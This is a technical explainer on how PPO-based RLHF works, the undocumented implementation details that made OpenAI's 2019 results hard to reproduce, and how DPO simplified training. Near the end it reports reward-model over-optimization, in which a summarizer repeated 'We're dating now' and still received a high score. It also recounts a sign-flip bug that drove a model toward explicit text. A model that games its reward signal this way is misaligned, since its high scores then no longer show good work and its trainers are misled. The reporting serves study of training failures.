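# Unwritten implementation details in PPO-based RLHF, and how far simpler training objectives made them unnecessary

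## How PPO-based RLHF works and what counts as tacit know-how

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a web page, which is a different task from answering a question well. RLHF narrows that gap, and it turned pretrained models into assistants. Researchers at OpenAI developed the version for language models in three papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to steer the style of short continuations and to train summarizers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) produced models whose summaries of Reddit posts people preferred to the posters' own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human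 feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a wide range of customers' requests and produced InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

All three papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO works on language models, but it has many components, and the published descriptions left out much about how to configure them. In 2023, direct preference optimization (DPO) made it possible to avoid most of those components by training the model directly on preference pairs with a classification-style loss. DPO is said to have removed a barrier that kept outsiders from copying the leading laboratories.

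### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

In the first stage of training, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model trains on those answers with the usual next-token objective. This produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 training prompts for this stage and went over them 16 times. Judged by the loss on held-out examples, their models were overfitting after one pass, but they continued because further passes improved both the reward scores and the human ratings.

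Next, people compare answers instead of writing them. Ziegler and colleagues had found early on that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful. The comparisons train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new output layer that produces one number in place of the layer that produces token probabilities. Its loss is

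$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the answers the labeler preferred and rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons in the dataset, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying $\sigma$ to the difference between the two scores gives the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the preferred answer scores 1.0 and the rejected one −0.5, the difference is 1.5, the estimated probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70.

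This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and implementers have to set it before reinforcement learning starts. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Data handling can also cause problems. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together prevented this.

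### One PPO training step

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action, is the language model. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy, the reference model, stays frozen so that the policy's drift from it can be measured.

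A training step opens with a batch of prompts, which need no human answers. The policy writes an answer to each, sampling one token after another until it produces the EOS token, the special token that marks the end of an answer. The reward model scores the finished answer. From that score the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

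Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over many sampled answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues say the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, because the reward model's scores mean little for other kinds of answers. Ziegler and colleagues add that in their style tasks the term kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities their labelers were not judging.

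The reward model scores the whole answer, but PPO updates the policy token by token. The logarithm in the KL penalty splits into a sum over tokens, so each token can carry its own share of the penalty. Lambert describes the usual arrangement in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF. Only the last token receives the reward model's score, and the reward for every earlier token is just its share of the KL penalty.

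That leaves the problem of credit. A high score shows that the answer was good without showing which tokens made it so. PPO deals with this by means of a value head, an added output layer that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) defines the advantage of a token in the simplest way, as the reward that actually followed minus the reward the value head had predicted. Most RLHF code uses a smoothed version, generalized advantage estimation, which goes back to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

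$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

$r_t$ is the reward on token $t$, $s_t$ is the text before that token, and $V(s_t)$ is the value head's prediction at that point. $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one token, meaning its reward plus any change in the prediction. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, which adds up the surprises from token $t$ onward. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 1, so they used no discounting. $\lambda$, a constant between 0 and 1, makes later surprises count for less. When $\lambda$ is 1, the formula reduces to the simple definition, which is unbiased but noisy. Lower values rely more on the value head's predictions.

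Now the policy can change. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and the danger is overdoing it. PPO maximizes the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

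Here $a_t$ is the token the policy chose, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answers, before any updates on them, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ therefore starts at 1 and measures how far the token's probability has moved since. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The minimum makes the rule asymmetric. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the full correction still applies. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while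 using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the frozen reference model over the whole run. The value head is trained at the same time to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the estimated returns. Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch, discarded it, and sampled new answers from the updated policy. This repeated sampling makes PPO an online method. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, because PPO alone had reduced the model's performance on standard benchmarks.

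This training requires four models in memory. The policy generates the answers and is trained. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty and the reward model scores finished answers, and both stay frozen. The value model supplies the predictions used to compute the advantages, and is also trained. For models with 7 billion parameters, Lambert puts each at about 14 gigabytes, or 56 in all, before counting gradients and optimizer state. The old policy doesn't have to be kept as a fifth model because the program only needs to store the probabilities it gave. Some implementations avoid a separate value model by adding a value head to the policy's network. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate because updates to the value function could otherwise damage the policy early in training. The four models can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter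 reward model throughout, because they had found that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

### Four tokens through the step

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and a partly trained policy samples the tokens "It", "is", "Paris" and EOS. The reward model scores the answer 1.0. Let $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The numbers below are invented.

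| Token | Probability, policy | Probability, reference | Log ratio | Reward | Value prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| EOS | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.22 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The policy now assigns "Paris" a higher probability than the reference model does, so that token receives a penalty of 0.05. The policy assigns the EOS token a slightly lower probability than the reference model does, so the reward at that token is slightly above the score of 1.0. The four rewards sum to 0.95.

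The advantages are computed backward from the last token. At the EOS token, the reward of 1.02 exceeded the value head's prediction of 0.90, an error of 0.12. At "Paris", the prediction rose from 0.60 to 0.90, and subtracting the penalty of 0.05 from that rise leaves 0.25. Adding 0.95 times the EOS error of 0.12 gives an advantage of 0.37. After the first token, "It", the prediction fell from 0.50 to 0.40, so on its own the token looks like a mistake, but the positive errors at later tokens raise its advantage to 0.40.

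All four tokens should therefore become more likely. "It" began with a probability of 0.50, so its clipping threshold for this batch is 1.2 times that, or 0.60. If the first pass raises the probability to 0.56, the ratio is 1.12 and the next pass can raise it further. At 0.61 the ratio is 1.22, so clipping applies and the token stops contributing to the update. For "is" the threshold would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never applies. The value head moves toward the returns it should have predicted, which are 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 1.02.

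The step so far has followed the formulas, but working code does more. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) lists over twenty details of a functioning pipeline. One is whitening the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The clipped objective doesn't include this operation. If this one answer were the whole batch, whitening would turn its advantages into 0.26, 1.23, 0.05 and −1.55. The EOS token's mild upward push would become a downward push, the strongest of the four, and the policy would learn to keep generating text after "Paris". Real batches hold hundreds of answers and the effect is seldom this crude, but an operation missing from the formula can still reverse the direction of an update.

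Lambert says that the hardest bugs in such programs are silent ones, where training continues but the model learns the wrong thing. For example, the score may be placed at the end of a padded row of tokens instead of on the answer's last real token. Someone can therefore copy the equations faithfully and still fail without seeing an error message.

### Tacit knowledge

The idea that practitioners know more than their papers contain is older than machine learning. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His example in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) was cycling, which people do well with no idea, or quite a wrong one, of how they keep their balance. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that were building copies of a gas laser announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in 1970.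 Nobody Collins spoke to had managed it from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved. A member of the original laboratory remarked that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Secrecy was only part of the trouble, because even the laboratories with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossible. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) later defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. This definition covers knowledge that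 scientists could write down but have not, as well as the kind Polanyi described.

Unlike a laser, a released program contains the settings its authors used, including those they never thought about. The details of an RLHF run therefore fall into three grades, depending on where an outsider could have found them when the original team published.

A detail counts as printed if the paper states it. For instance, Stiennon and colleagues give $\lambda$, $\beta$, the learning rates and the batch sizes, and say that they initialized the value function from the reward model.

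Code-only details are in released code and nowhere else. Ziegler and colleagues name the PPO program they used, list a few settings, and say that they kept "default values for the other parameters", so a reader has to look up those values in the program. Released code can also be incomplete. Their public code ran only with a model of 124 million parameters, while the main experiments used one of 774 million.

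Unwritten details are known only to the people who did the work, and others must ask or guess. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's summarization model, they knew that its PPO training had run for a million episodes on a dataset with 116,722 training examples, so they made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through the data repeatedly. Some unwritten knowledge comes in earlier, in the human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues told their labelers that there were no hard and fast rules for weighing one merit of a summary against another, and that they would learn this through practice and feedback. Polanyi described medical students learning diagnosis in much the same way.

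The borders between the grades are not always sharp, because a published detail can be ambiguous without the code. Stiennon and colleagues report drawing the initial weights of the reward model's output layer from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the network. Huang and colleagues found a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ in the code and call the printed version a minor typo. The difference may be only notation. If the second number in the paper's formula is a variance, the paper and the code agree; if it is a standard deviation, a reader who follows the paper gets weights about 45 times too small at the width of the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

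By Collins's definition, only unwritten details are tacit in the full sense, since code is a set of instructions. Code-only details are closer to what he calls concealed knowledge, which includes details left out for lack of journal space as well as those kept secret deliberately. He does not find this category very interesting philosophically, but the distinction matters in practice. Someone trying to reproduce a result can find a code-only detail in some days of careful reading if they suspect it is there, but may need a long series of failed runs to discover an unwritten one.

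### The claim about DPO

The first half of the claim is that competent outsiders could not reproduce the published PPO results from the papers alone, because the papers left out necessary details. Huang and colleagues say that OpenAI's pipeline had proved hard to reproduce, and they list subtle implementation details as the first reason. Their other reasons are that answers to general instructions are hard to evaluate and that the models take a long time to train.

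The second half of the claim is that DPO largely removed the barrier. DPO has no separate reward model, no value head and no sampling during training, so it lacks most of the parts of PPO-based RLHF that could depend on unpublished details. Huang and colleagues call it the more accessible technique. Collins lists several ways a difficult procedure can become routine, including a "turnkey" method that packages the skill so that users no longer need it. On this claim, DPO is the turnkey version of RLHF. PPO once had a similar reputation. Schulman and colleagues recommended it as much simpler than the method it replaced, since it required changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program.

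The claim that unwritten know-how kept outsiders from using PPO-based RLHF and the claim that DPO removed the need for it could each be wrong independently. Outsiders may have lacked computing power or preference data more than know-how, in which case DPO helped mainly by requiring fewer resources. Or the know-how may have been a real barrier, but DPO's simpler loss may have brought unwritten details of its own.

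## OpenAI's 2019 training code and its reproduction in 2023

OpenAI released a program called lm-human-preferences with the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, making public working code for training a reward model and running PPO on a language model. By 2023 the program was hard to run because it was written in version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine learning library that most researchers had abandoned. In October of that year, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra described a version rewritten in the more current libraries PyTorch and JAX. Their post, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, appeared on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and develops software for them, before the similarly titled paper on summarization.

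The rewrite covers the paper's two style tasks. In both, the model takes up to 64 tokens from a novel and generates the next 24. The continuation should be positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other.

### Getting the old program to run

Huang and colleagues first had to run OpenAI's original code to check their version against it, but part of its data had disappeared. Ecosyste.ms' *Code for the paper Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reproduces notes in which OpenAI says it moved its files from one cloud provider to another and warns that the code "may no longer work". The missing files included the passages from novels and part of the summarization data, and a Hugging Face user, shuyuthriving, asked for copies in *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*. Huang and colleagues substituted similar public datasets and could not tell whether this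 affected performance. They also switched off the step in OpenAI's code that cut passages to start and end at a full stop, because the public version of the novels already came in whole sentences.

The hardware was just as restrictive. The program splits a large batch across eight graphics processors (GPUs) and cannot process it in smaller pieces, so a single GPU runs out of memory. Eight of Nvidia's V100 GPUs with 16 gigabytes each also run out, and the newer A100 doesn't work with TensorFlow 1. That left eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon rented out, for $31.21 an hour. Huang and colleagues attribute the A100 failure to an incompatibility with "Cuda 8+" (CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs). This must be a mistake, because the installation instructions in an earlier copy of OpenAI's notes, Ecosyste.ms' *amir22010/lm-human-preferences*, require CUDA 10.0.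 They probably meant compute capability 8.0, Nvidia's label for the A100's hardware generation.

In *lm-human-preference-details*, published under the user name vwxyzjn, Huang ran the original program and its reproduction with the same data, settings and starting model, and plotted 17 logged quantities for each task over ten random seeds, including the reward, the KL divergence and the value loss. The curves nearly coincide, which is good evidence that the reproduction is faithful. The comparison did not retest the 2019 findings, because it used the small 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and involved no new human ratings. In the original experiments with a larger model, labelers preferred the trained model's descriptive continuations to the untrained model's 86 percent of the time.

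The table lists the main details that Huang and colleagues had to match, and where an outsider could have found each in 2019.

| Detail | What the program does | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling length | Samples 24 tokens and ignores EOS | Length printed, treatment of EOS code-only |
| Missing full stop | Replaces the score with −1 | Printed |
| Reward gain and bias | Rescales scores to mean 0 and variance 1, before and after reward model training | Target printed, timing code-only |
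| KL penalty | Charges each token its own share | Formula for whole answers printed, split code-only |
| Adaptive β | Adjusts β toward a target KL divergence | Printed in a slightly different form |
| Sampling temperature | Divides the policy's logits by 0.7 | Printed |
| Dropout | Switches it off | Printed |
| Value head | Starts with every weight at zero | Code-only |
| Value clipping | Limits how far each prediction moves per batch | Code-only |
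| Whitening | Rescales rewards and advantages | Code-only |
| Learning rate | Lowers it to zero over the run | Code-only |
| Adam's epsilon | Sets a constant in the optimizer | Code-only, with a different effect in PyTorch |

Every detail in the table appears in the code, but seldom with a reason. Huang and colleagues report testing only two of them, the temperature and Adam's epsilon. For the others, the likely harm from leaving them out has to be inferred from how the algorithm works, although later ablation studies measured some of it.

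### From a continuation to a score

The program always samples 24 tokens. If the policy produces an EOS token, sampling continues and the text after it counts as part of the continuation. Hugging Face's text generation software normally stops at EOS, so anyone porting the program to it has to turn this off. Passing in a configuration without an EOS token has no effect because the model's stored configuration overrides it, so Huang and colleagues had to change the stored one. Without this change, continuations would vary in length and runs would stop matching OpenAI's without any error message. OpenAI's later summarization code does stop at EOS.

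Next, the program looks for the first full stop at or after token 16 and replaces everything after it with padding, a filler token that keeps all rows the same length. The reward model scores the shortened text. If there is no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, the program replaces the score with −1. Ziegler and colleagues call the full stop a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. The rule made the labelers' work easier because they saw only continuations that ended at a full stop. Without it, the policy would have little reason to finish a sentence in time, and the reward model would often be scoring fragments unlike the texts it was trained on. Huang and colleagues list the rule under "rejection sampling". Ziegler and colleagues use that term only for the labelers' examples, where the program redrew continuations until one qualified. During PPO, the program penalizes failed continuations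 instead of redrawing them.

OpenAI's code reads the reward model's score at the last position in the row, which after shortening is usually padding. The code therefore makes the network's output at each padding position repeat the output at the last real token. It also skips padding when it numbers positions. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a row with one real token, two padding tokens and three more real tokens gets the position numbers 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the outputs at both padding positions match the first token's. A port that reads the score at the same position without handling padding this way would get a meaningless number.

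The penalty of −1 also depends on the scale of the other scores, which a reward model's training loss leaves partly arbitrary. The program therefore multiplies each raw score by a gain $g$ and adds a bias $b$. To choose them, it sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0, samples continuations from the original pretrained model, and measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. To give the rescaled scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it then sets

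$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -g\mu$$

If the raw scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the gain is 0.25 and the bias is −0.5, so a raw score of 2 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1. The program sets the gain and bias once before training the reward model and again afterward, both times using continuations from the pretrained model.

On this scale, −1 means one standard deviation worse than the pretrained model's average continuation. Without rescaling, the raw scores might average −3, and a fixed score of −1 would then reward the policy for failing to finish its sentences. The scale also affects how strongly a given KL coefficient β restrains the policy. If the raw scores varied four times as much, the same β would restrain it only a quarter as strongly.

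### The sign of the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues illustrate the per-token KL penalty with a three-token response. The reference model gives the tokens log probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87, and the updated policy gives them −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23, for differences of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The reward model scores the response 0.4, which is assigned to the last token.

With β at 0.15, the three rewards should be 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. Huang and colleagues' example adds β times the difference instead of subtracting it, which gives −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495. The total is then 0.44 instead of 0.36, so a program written from the example would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model.

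The error is only in the explanation. In the logs that vwxyzjn published from OpenAI's original program, one continuation has a score of 1.86, a KL divergence of 7.88 and a total of 0.68, which is 1.86 minus 0.15 times 7.88. The rewritten program also subtracts the penalty, as its logs show. So does the formula in Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a report on TRL, a training library von Werra had started earlier.

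OpenAI's own team once made a much worse mistake with signs. Ziegler and colleagues recount that a reorganization of the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. One reading that fits their account is that the program was maximizing

$$-\left(r_\phi + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = -r_\phi - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

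The two flips cancel for the penalty, which still keeps the policy close to natural language, but training now pushes the policy toward the lowest scores. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent, and its output remained fluent throughout. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, would have allowed a labeler to halt the run.

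### Adjusting β during training

A fixed β does not produce a fixed amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments, including the style tasks with human labels, they chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β after each batch:

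$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

$\text{KL}_t$ is the measured divergence, and $e_t$ is the relative error, limited to 20 percent in either direction. The constant $K$ sets the speed of adjustment. Its printed value is 0.1, but in the code it is the number of episodes (sampled continuations) per update divided by a "horizon" of 10,000.

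Suppose β is 0.15, the target divergence is 6, the measured divergence is 9 and each update uses 512 episodes. The divergence is 50 percent above the target, but the clip limits the error used in the update to 20 percent. $K$ is 512/10,000, or 0.0512, so β grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2 × 0.0512 = 1.01024, to about 0.1515. Even at this maximum rate, β would take about 68 updates to double, so one unusual batch has little effect.

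The paper and the code differ slightly here. With a batch of 1,024 episodes, the size Ziegler and colleagues give for the style tasks, the code's $K$ is about 0.102, which agrees with the paper's 0.1. With 512 episodes, the controller adjusts half as fast per update. The paper gives a target of 10 for the sentiment task and 6 for the descriptive one, while the code settings that Huang and colleagues list use 6 for both.

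Huang and colleagues describe the controller as measuring the divergence between the current policy and the previous one, but the formula by Ziegler and colleagues uses the divergence from the original model, which serves as the reference. PyTorch's documentation for a controller based on OpenAI's file also describes the divergence from the original model. If a program followed the mistaken description, the measured divergence would always be far below 6, because successive policies differ very little, and β would halve about every 67 updates until the penalty had practically vanished.

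The rewritten program's logs provide a check on the controller, because dividing the difference between score and total reward by the KL divergence gives β at that point in training. β started at 0.15 in both runs and had risen to about 0.165 in the sentiment run and 0.37 in the descriptive run, so the controller had to raise it much more in the descriptive task. Adaptive control of β has largely gone out of use. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners have returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty at all in much training on reasoning tasks, and TRL has dropped its version of the controller.

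### Temperature and dropout

A language model produces a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits to probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 before this conversion makes the likely tokens even more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for the style tasks to improve the quality of the samples. They treated the division as a permanent change to the model, so all later sampling and training used the divided logits.

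The division by temperature is easy to leave out of a port, because text generation software usually treats temperature as an option that affects only sampling. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and the others are negligible. At a temperature of 0.7, the policy picks the first token 81 percent of the time. If the training code computes that token's probability from the undivided logits, it gets 73 percent. The KL penalty and PPO's clipped ratio would then use probabilities from a different distribution than the one that produced the answers. When Huang and colleagues left out the division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than it should have and performance got worse.

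Dropout, a common technique against overfitting that disables a random selection of a network's units on each pass, would disturb the probabilities in a different way. The probability ratio in PPO's objective would move away from 1 by chance even if no parameter had changed, and clipping would exclude some tokens from the update for no good reason. Ziegler and colleagues say in one sentence that they did not use dropout for policy training, but do not explain why.

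### The value head and whitening

The value head's weights and bias all start at zero, so it initially predicts zero future reward at every token. The first advantages therefore depend only on the actual rewards. If λ is 0.95, the last of the 24 tokens receives the full score and the first receives about 31 percent of it. Random starting weights would add arbitrary predictions, and the policy would learn partly from noise until the value head improved. The reward model's output layer can safely start from random weights because it finishes training before PPO uses it. During training, the program also clips the value head's predictions, much as PPO clips the policy's ratio, so that they cannot move far in response to one batch.

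Whitening appears in the code as a short function. For a batch of numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it computes

$$\text{whiten}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}}\ \ (+\,\mu \text{ if the mean should stay where it was})$$

A tiny constant in the whitening step prevents division by zero. The program whitens the rewards but keeps their mean, then computes the advantages from them and whitens those to a mean of zero. This keeps the updates at a similar size as the raw rewards grow or shrink during training. The `shift_mean` option controls whether whitening keeps the mean. Huang and colleagues write that setting it to true restores the original mean, but the code they print does so when the option is false.

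Whitening changes the proportions between rewards even when it keeps their mean. Take a batch in which every continuation has 24 tokens, with a reward of 1 on the last token and 0 on the others. After whitening, the last token's reward is 4.84 and each of the others has −0.17. The rewards still add up to 1, but every token before the last now has a small penalty. As long as all continuations are equally long, the total penalty is the same for each. If the lengths varied, it would push the policy toward shorter text, so this piece of code depends on the program continuing to sample past EOS. Later libraries don't always whiten rewards; Swift's documentation, for example, lists it as off by default.

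A reader commenting on the post asked whether the whitening function should divide by PyTorch's `rsqrt` instead of multiplying by it. Multiplying is correct because `rsqrt` returns one divided by the square root. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 0.2, so multiplying makes the differences between rewards about five times larger, while dividing would shrink them to about a fifth.

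TensorFlow and PyTorch also compute variance differently by default. TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, while PyTorch divides it by one less than that number. For nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, Huang and colleagues obtained a variance of 0.067 and a lowest whitened reward of 0.05 with TensorFlow's method, compared with 0.075 and 0.14 with PyTorch's. The difference is negligible for a batch of 512 continuations, which has 12,288 token rewards.

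### Adam's epsilon

Both programs used Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks, but the two libraries implemented it differently, which had a large effect. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, $m_t$, and the squared gradient, $v_t$. It moves the parameter roughly in proportion to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, so parameters with small gradients still take steps of a normal size. A small constant, epsilon ($\epsilon$), keeps the denominator away from zero.

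Both averages start at zero and are therefore too low early in training. Adam corrects for this with the factors $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ is the step number and the usual values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. (These have nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) PyTorch and TensorFlow apply the correction at different points. With $\alpha$ as the learning rate, the change in a parameter is

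$$\text{PyTorch:}\quad -\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

$$\text{TensorFlow:}\quad -\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The formulas are identical except for the last term. Both come from the original paper on Adam, which presents PyTorch's version as the main algorithm and mentions TensorFlow's as a variant. At the first step, $\sqrt{1-0.999}$ is 0.032, so an epsilon of 0.00001 in PyTorch has the same effect as one of about 0.0000003 in TensorFlow, which is about 32 times smaller. The difference shrinks to about threefold after 100 steps and about 25% after 1,000.

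The effect depends on the size of the gradient. At the first step, with epsilon at 0.00001, a parameter whose gradient is 0.01 moves by almost the full learning rate in both libraries. If its gradient is only 0.00001, it moves by half the learning rate in PyTorch and by 3 percent of it in TensorFlow. TensorFlow's version therefore makes smaller early updates to parameters with tiny gradients, similar to an unintended warm-up.

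To isolate the effect of the Adam implementation, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program. They compared the first two epochs of training under OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam, PyTorch's Adam, and their own PyTorch version, which followed TensorFlow's formula.

| Measurement after two epochs | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
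|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Approximate KL divergence between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |

With PyTorch's Adam, one token had already become 81 percent more likely. PPO's clipping threshold was 20 percent, but clipping cannot prevent a single step from overshooting it. The ratios hit the threshold 4.4 times as often as in OpenAI's program, and the policy moved about six times as far by the KL measure. The custom optimizer brought all these numbers close to OpenAI's, which strongly suggests that epsilon caused the differences.

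Despite this difference, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 ended up performing roughly the same under both optimizers. The effect was larger on the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Its KL divergence and reward both spiked early in training, especially on the sentiment task, where the divergence reached 17.5 with one random seed against a target of 6. Huang and colleagues regard this as over-optimization of the reward model. They also suggest that the aggressive early updates might explain a common complaint among practitioners that the measured KL divergence sometimes turns negative, but they did not test this.

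Someone could copy the exact epsilon from OpenAI's program into PyTorch and get a different algorithm, because the meaning of the number depended on the library. Careful reading of the code would not have revealed this. Huang and colleagues could detect it because they had the original program running beside their own.

### The summaries they could not reproduce

Huang and colleagues did not reproduce the paper's summarization tasks. On those tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had trained "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped unimportant openings. In summaries of Reddit posts, 71 percent of the sentences were copied. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, attributes the copying to labelers' preference for copied sentences when the team had asked them only to ensure accuracy.

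A training run on the Reddit task took almost four days, cost nearly $3,000, and used only about 30 percent of the GPUs' capacity. The reward went up as it should, but the model's outputs did not copy the source text, and many did not summarize it either. In one sample that Huang and colleagues published in a later version of the post, someone wondered whether to cut off relatives on social media, and the model repeated "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model gave this 2.09, a high score on a scale meant to average 0. Another response, which scored −0.48, began with a reasonable sentence about a playing card but continued after an EOS token with an unrelated news story about a jailed family.

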